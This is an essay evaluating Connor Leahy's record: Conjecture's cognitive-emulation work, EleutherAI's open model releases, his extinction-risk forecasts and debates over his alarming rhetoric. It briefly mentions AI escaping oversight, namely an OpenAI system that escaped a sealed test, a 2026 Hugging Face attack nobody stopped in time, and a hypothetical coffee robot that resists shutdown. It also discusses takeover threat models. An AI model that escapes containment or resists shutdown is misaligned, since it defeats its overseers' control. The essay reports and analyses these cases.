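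The plan was ambitious, and outsiders found it hard to assess because Conjecture kept the details secret. Commenters asked for a concrete research path and, according to the critics, got no answer.

A year later the company sounded very confident. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) admitted that most of what Conjecture had tried had not worked, but said that after "many months of dead ends" it had found something, and its staff of 20 were now "all in" on cognitive emulation. He wrote that such a system, given ten simple tasks, would do all ten in order without ever failing, but the post contained no test results. The first business customers had signed up.

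By December 2024 cognitive emulation had become a more distant goal. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out five phases of work, with cognitive emulation as the last. They said they had already done a fair amount of work on it, but introduced it as something worth speculating about. Their public offerings were Tactics, an online platform for building AI applications, and CTAC, a programming language they called an early proof of concept. Tactics could turn a one-line program asking a language model for "a random fluffy mammal" into a working web service.

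This was a sensible product for programmers but a long way from solving the problem Leahy had described. Users could read the program around the language model, but the model itself, which they could choose from several suppliers, was as opaque as before.

Leahy and Alfour also wanted to see how the model worked inside. Their idea was to train an "empty" language model on patterns of reasoning without facts, then add facts one at a time and check what the model had inferred from each. They could not afford to build one, but said they had made "significant progress" on a cheaper version that adjusted existing models, though it was unlikely to appear in a product soon.

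Leahy and Alfour's best illustration was Voyager, a system built by others. It used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs, which it saved and reused for harder tasks. It stored everything it learned as ordinary code, so a person could inspect it. Early programs did simple things such as crafting a chest. Later the library filled up with clumsy ones, including a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour treated this clutter as the central engineering problem of their third phase, and they had yet to solve it.

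Fifteen months after the roadmap, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing. There is no good public evidence that cognitive emulation ever achieved the reliability he had promised in 2024. The critics' doubts about it look sound, and the judgment was Leahy's own, unlike with the 2022 posts. The failure fits what he now tells politicians, that nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. But it also means that his confidence in early 2024 was misplaced, which is a reason for caution about his other confident claims.

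### From open releases to secrecy

In June 2019, Leahy announced that his student project had reproduced GPT-2. He planned to publish the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), as many as OpenAI's largest version. Other people persuaded him to hold it back, and in July he instead released the training code and some smaller models, about the size of those OpenAI had already made public.

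His large model turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2. Leahy admitted that the code he used to measure its performance was faulty and that he had mixed test material into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. He had also tested it only halfway through training. He said he "got cold feet" when he realised what he might have, and acted rashly. He finally released the model on 13 November 2019, about a week after OpenAI released its own.

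The critics saw this as carelessness about whether his claims were true, which they thought had persisted. That seems harsh on a student who corrected himself in public, and they granted that even a partial copy was impressive for an undergraduate. It is more interesting, given his later views, that he had already accepted an argument for withholding a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

At EleutherAI, Leahy had supported releasing models openly. The group published the Pile, a large training dataset, in December 2020, GPT-Neo in March 2021, and GPT-J-6B in June 2021. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was then the largest open model of its kind. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, followed in February 2022. Leahy argued in 2021 that these releases would help alignment. Much safety research requires access to a model's internal numbers, and hardly anyone outside the big companies had a large model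 to study.

Some of that research did follow. A team studying how models store facts used GPT-J to locate and edit individual facts, and other academic groups used the model widely. EleutherAI later helped develop a tool for reading a model's provisional answer at each stage of its processing. The 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders reported the first serious test of Conjecture's most successful idea. It relied on Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI released after Leahy had left for Conjecture.

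The critics thought the harm outweighed this. They said that most of what EleutherAI published under Leahy made models more capable, and that its sponsors cared more about access to powerful models than about safety. One sponsor, CoreWeave, supplied computing power and then used the models to sell a commercial service. Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety, was among those who had warned Leahy privately that an open collective would be hard to control.

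The critique's main example was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was active in EleutherAI's online chat and recruited much of his first team there. The company raised $100 million, paid some of EleutherAI's key staff and supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities going to Stability and those working on alignment going to Conjecture. At the time of the critique, Mostaque and Leahy both sat on EleutherAI's board.

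EleutherAI clearly helped Stability AI get started, but it is less clear that this sped up the race to AGI. The critics conceded that Stability had made few advances in methods and that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stability never became a serious rival to those companies, and Mostaque resigned in March 2024. Stability's more lasting effect was probably to make open release seem normal, which is awkward for Leahy because he later changed his mind about open models.

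In July 2022, five months after GPT-NeoX-20B, Leahy published Conjecture's infohazard policy, which restricted who could see research that might speed up dangerous AI. Staff worked on separate projects and might not know that other projects existed. Only Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. The critics called it one of the strictest policies at any AI company, stricter than they would have recommended, and worried that it left nobody else able to judge the company's strategy. Conjecture hoped other organisations would copy it. Several praised it, but by mid-2023 none had publicly adopted anything similar.

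### Inconsistency or a change of view

Leahy's side has explained the reversal as a response to stronger models. The notes to his 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking describe a move from open to closed work as capabilities outran people's ability to control them. In its reply to the critique, Conjecture defended the old releases as small models that came out "pre-Chinchilla". Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, beat a rival four times its size because DeepMind had trained it on much more data. Until that result showed that size was a much poorer guide to capability than it had seemed, people could reasonably think that a model needed hundreds of billions of parameters to be formidable, and that one with 6 or 20 billion was safely behind.

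The dates fit this account well. EleutherAI's last big release under Leahy came a month before Chinchilla, and the secrecy policy came four months after Chinchilla. Every model he helped release was also well behind what private companies already had. GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which was by then nearly two years old.

But EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters because it lacked the computing power to go further. Its stated goal, which Leahy endorsed, was to match the largest GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, and give the model away. With enough computing power, he would presumably have helped release a large model. The critics also had a fair point that EleutherAI could have given vetted researchers access before publishing to everyone.

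Leahy and Conjecture do not describe EleutherAI as a mistake. Conjecture says on its website that the collective also hosted early discussions of the risks of advanced AI, and in 2024 Leahy still wrote warmly of the company's "humble roots" there.

The charge of hypocrisy is weak, since Leahy stopped releasing models when he changed his mind and then bound his own company to unusual secrecy. The charge of poor foresight is stronger. He now argues against open models on the grounds that nobody can take them back. That argument did not depend on Chinchilla, and people he respected were making it before EleutherAI's largest release. He judged that the models were too weak for it to matter. He was probably right about those models, but he was helping to build a habit of open release that would continue when the models were stronger.

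## Whether his alarming language helps or harms his cause

In 2023 Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, headlined an interview with Leahy "We are super, super fucked". That October he and Alfour attacked other safety researchers in a post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, and wrote that unless AGI progress stopped, "there's more than a 10% chance we all die". In October 2025 the German YouTube channel Everlast AI published an interview with him titled *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*. The title means "AI researcher sounds the ALARM" and continues "We have 18 months left!", though in the description the channel claims only that 18 months may remain before a point of no return.

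Critics complain that Leahy is surer of his claims than the evidence allows, and that his manner loses the cause allies and credibility. The second complaint could be true even if all his claims were right. The anonymous critics of Conjecture made it while saying they were glad that the public was paying more attention to AI risk.

### How sure he should be

In December 2022 Leahy had a written discussion with Rohin Shah, a more optimistic safety researcher at DeepMind. The moderator asked them how likely it was that AI would get out of control and disempower humanity. Shah said it was less likely than not, while Leahy said 90 per cent and joked that it would be 99 if he were more overconfident.

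They agreed on a surprising amount. Both expected AI to keep getting more capable, and both thought a system could learn goals its makers had not intended. Shah also accepted that a cleverer system would be better at improving itself, and expected this to become a runaway process at some point.

They disagreed about how suddenly it would happen. Leahy argued that training a system on more and more tasks favours general skills, which carry over to new tasks, but that nothing guarantees the intended goals will carry over too. A weak system might seem to want to help people, and its makers would discover what it had really learned only when it became able to do something like hook everyone up to "super heroin". He expected this change to come fast because it had been fast for humans, who went from farming to space flight in about 10,000 years. He attributed human progress to bigger brains, then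 language and culture, then better methods of thinking, and saw no reason why AI couldn't gain from all three without the limits of biology.

Shah thought a system would have to become coherent, meaning able to pursue an aim consistently, before it could take over the world. He expected at least a year between systems as coherent as people and one that could take over, with other noticeable things happening first. By then, he hoped, trained teams with better tools would be catching and correcting models' bad behaviour. Leahy answered that this assumed the solution, because in worlds where people develop the tools to solve alignment, they solve alignment. Shah expected the tools because people were trying to build them. Leahy pointed out that only about 200 people were, and that people often try things and fail.

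Leahy's complaint was fair, since Shah had described a success without showing that it was likely. But Leahy's own arguments don't justify a figure of 90 per cent either. His first reason for expecting a sudden jump was that nobody could rule one out and that it would be catastrophic. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it gives little indication of how probable the jump is. His other reason relies on the history of one species. He also told Shah that he took seriously the possibility that alignment would be easy, which the headlines about him leave out.

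Other safety researchers are divided too, though some share Leahy's high estimate of the risk. The leaders of MIRI, a California research institute that has warned about AI for over two decades, put extinction at upward of 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response, according to *The Problem*. In one survey of about 60 people who work on existential risk, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, though nine said 70 or more. Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2026 that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Wiblin introduced this as a minority view in the field.

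The Hugging Face attack of 2026 gave some support to each man's view. The AI came nowhere near taking over the world, so a less serious incident did come first, as Shah expected. But nobody stopped the attack in time, which is hard to reconcile with his hope that supervisors would notice every time a model misbehaved.

### His forecasts so far

Leahy has attached dates to few of his predictions, and the ones without dates are hard to score.

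| When | What he forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A system with GPT-4's computing power and training data, and a person's coherence, might already be AGI, and by then it would be too late | Unproven. OpenAI's president says Astra could qualify as AGI, and people still control it |
| December 2022 | Understanding and supervising AI would get much harder as systems got stronger | Partly right. Researchers can see more inside models than they could in 2022, but an OpenAI system still escaped from a sealed test |
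| June 2023 | Systems like AutoGPT would end the world | Right that such systems would cause trouble. The rest has not happened, and he gave no date |
| October 2023 | People who spoke openly about extinction would gain allies | Came true, at least among politicians |
| Early 2024 | Conjecture's cognitive emulation would do ten simple tasks in order without ever failing | Failed. Conjecture closed without showing such a system |
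| October 2025 | Perhaps 18 months to a point of no return | Not due until about April 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | Superintelligence might come sooner than people expect | Too early to judge |

Leahy's clearest failure concerns his own company's work, the subject he knew best, while his clearest success is in politics. In September 2026, Axios called Bernie Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. A few years earlier, many of Leahy's colleagues thought such language would get them laughed at. So far, Leahy has been more accurate about how fast the technology would advance than about its consequences. Shah guessed in 2022 that runaway self-improvement would come in roughly 2050, which looks late if OpenAI's president is anywhere near right about Astra.

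Even in April 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the 18-month forecast was right, because life could look much the same before and after a point of no return. ControlAI also forecasts that superintelligence will exist by 2030, which is much easier to check.

Leahy's colleagues have also put numbers on guesses. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give about a 10 per cent chance of winning an international ban within a few years, and that $500 million a year would raise it to 30 per cent. The version they posted on the forum LessWrong originally had the 10 per cent figure in its title. A reader objected that the figure's only support was a footnote saying that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. One of the three replied that two of them had guessed separately and both landed near 10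 per cent. They then changed the title. Leahy was not an author, but the episode resembles his own interviews, in which he makes bold claims and then softens them when challenged.

### Critics who reject the risk altogether

Shah thinks extinction is possible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought people who imagined machines taking over were projecting human nature on to them, and that if a system turned out to be unsafe, nobody would build it.

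Leahy's example of the coffee robot directly answers the first point, because the robot resists being switched off without any wish for power. LeCun's second point is less convincing now, because the industry carried on after the Hugging Face attack.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems on society, makes a different objection. In 1953, American cigarette companies responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. This may well describe some company executives, whose warnings can make them sound responsible and their products seem powerful. It describes Leahy poorly, because he wants to make those companies' central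 project illegal. His warnings could still help them by accident if politicians give their limited attention to superintelligence and neglect the harm that existing products do.

### What his manner costs

The 2023 critics saw a "reasonable risk" that Leahy's outreach to politicians and journalists was alarmist and would make extinction risk less credible. They had also heard that Conjecture was losing policymakers' goodwill, and that it presented its staff to government as experts with standing among safety researchers, which the critics thought the staff lacked. Because their sources had asked for confidentiality, the critics gave no names, dates or meetings, and they admitted that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

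Outsiders cannot check those accounts. When Leahy testified to Canadian MPs, he claimed only to be an adviser to ControlAI, which is a small point in his favour, but that was two years later and on the record. The critics' wider fear, that he would damage everyone else's relations with officials, is easier to test. The number of UK parliamentarians who have since signed a statement about extinction is evidence against it, though that count would miss any official who heard Leahy once and then avoided the whole subject.

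Conjecture's leaders replied that disagreements about strategy were "bleeding into reputational accusations", and suspected that this was why people called them unilateral. The critics answered that they shared some of Conjecture's worries about support for the big AI companies, and that the disagreement had not influenced what they wrote. But the charge does involve strategy, because calling someone unilateral for telling ministers that AGI development should stop assumes that he should have got his colleagues' agreement first.

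Leahy and Alfour gave their fullest defence of plain speech in "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had met many people who privately thought that a saner world would already have stopped AGI progress, but who publicly supported something milder so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. They said that supporters presented these policies as a middle way, which led politicians to conclude that hardly anyone wanted to stop AGI progress. They accepted that honest people would lose influence in the short term, but thought honesty would work once enough people spoke up together.

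Experts who keep a view to themselves create a real problem, because politicians can't respond to it. But the best reply to Leahy and Alfour came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argued that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. The reader also objected that they had stretched the word "lie" to put their opponents on the defensive.

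The post is also hard to reconcile with its authors' own standard. Ten months earlier, Leahy had put the risk of losing control at 90 per cent. "More than 10%" is consistent with that, but few readers would guess the higher number from it. He probably wanted a sentence that many colleagues could sign, which is a sensible but tactical reason.

Leahy and Alfour had a good point about candour, but their use of the word "lying" diverted much of the discussion into an argument over its definition. The minimum-wage comment was by far the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, and another reader complained that people were arguing about tone when they should have been discussing whether to stop AGI. On LessWrong the post drew 74 comments but a score of only 14. Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington, said in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that it made many good points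 about candour but that the "lying and cowardice frames feel off". She said she used to have a very similar rant but had become more sympathetic to people working with government. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour said he was disappointed by readers who insisted that lies of omission were not lies.

Another objection is that warning people about AI's power could encourage them to pursue it. A LessWrong reader argued that early warnings had prompted Elon Musk to help start OpenAI, and that politicians who grasp how powerful the technology could be will race to control it. One of Miotti's co-authors replied that entrepreneurs and researchers had kept doing what they always did, while democratic governments are likely to be more cautious because they spread decisions among many people. Leahy's habit of calling superintelligence an adversary rather than a weapon should help a little,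 because governments have less reason to race for something they could not control.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics accuse Leahy's circle of saying too little about extinction. In January 2024 *Time* published a piece on his views, *To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes*. Around that time, ControlAI was campaigning against deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. Its campaign page warned that anyone with internet access could make one from a single photo or a ten-second voice clip, and that people used them for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse.

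Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later called the page misleading. He thought it used selected statistics to exaggerate the problem, and suspected that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour defended the content, saying that most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent and that the campaign had a separate report with the full arguments. As for motive, he wrote that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns, including this one, "to get things going funding-wise".

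By then he regarded such campaigns as a mistake. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) criticised policy groups for avoiding the subject of extinction, and gave ControlAI's early work as an example. The *Time* piece is less open to this criticism because its title made Leahy's ultimate worry clear.

When a commenter accused ControlAI's leaders of being "consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" of existential risk, Miotti replied with a list of times he, Leahy and Alfour had spoken publicly about extinction. The list runs from Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023 and a Cambridge Union debate a month later to television appearances in May 2026. It is a good answer to the claim that they hid their views, but not to the charge of alarmism, and a critic who thinks they talk about extinction too much could use it as evidence. Miotti offered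 only a few examples, but none falls between October 2023 and October 2024, the period in which the deepfake piece appeared, so they do little to settle the argument about that campaign.

### Whether talk of extinction persuades people

MPs and their staff who first saw ControlAI's UK campaign statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. García Martínez, who had given over 140 briefings by early 2026, concluded that campaigners should not drop a message they care about because of a few early reactions.

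The signatures show that a campaign can use the word and still win politicians' support, but not whether the word helps, because ControlAI did not ask a similar group to sign a version without it.

Studies of the general public are less encouraging. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which researches protest and social movements, reported a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental damage scored highest with 100 points, job losses scored 58, and extinction came last with 14. The scores are probably relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. The trial also measured action, and more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

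*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, suggests that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. In a test of messages on about a thousand people, extinction again came last, while jobs and children did best.

The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. A much-repeated finding is that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while warnings about extinction became more common. This is weak evidence that the warnings backfired. One survey can't measure a change over two years, so the 67 per cent presumably comes from an earlier poll. Different wording or a different mix of countries could explain much of the drop. Trippenbach and colleagues also used survey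 data from five countries, apparently Seismic's, so the two results are not independent.

Hoes and Gilardi tested a different fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophe, a source of present-day harm, or a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms. This seems to weaken Kayser-Bril's objection, at least as it applies to the public.

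These results matter to ControlAI because Miotti and colleagues plan to reach the public as well as politicians. They have a reasonable argument against reading too much into the low scores, that a general dislike of AI produces weak laws aimed at the wrong thing. Someone who opposes a data centre because it could raise their electricity bill is not asking for a ban on superintelligence. But ControlAI needs mass support, and the subject it has chosen moved people least in both tests.

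None of this isolates Leahy's own effect. The experiments varied the subject of a message but left out the speaker, and most UK parliamentarians heard about extinction from García Martínez and her colleagues. A proper test would present the same argument twice, once in his words and once in calmer ones. García Martínez's experience suggests that the calmer version might work better in Parliament, where so many people are trying to influence politicians that a confident performance makes them suspicious. She found that speaking carefully, without performing, made them less guarded. The closest evidence about Leahy himself is the mixed reception he got from the Canadian Senate committee.
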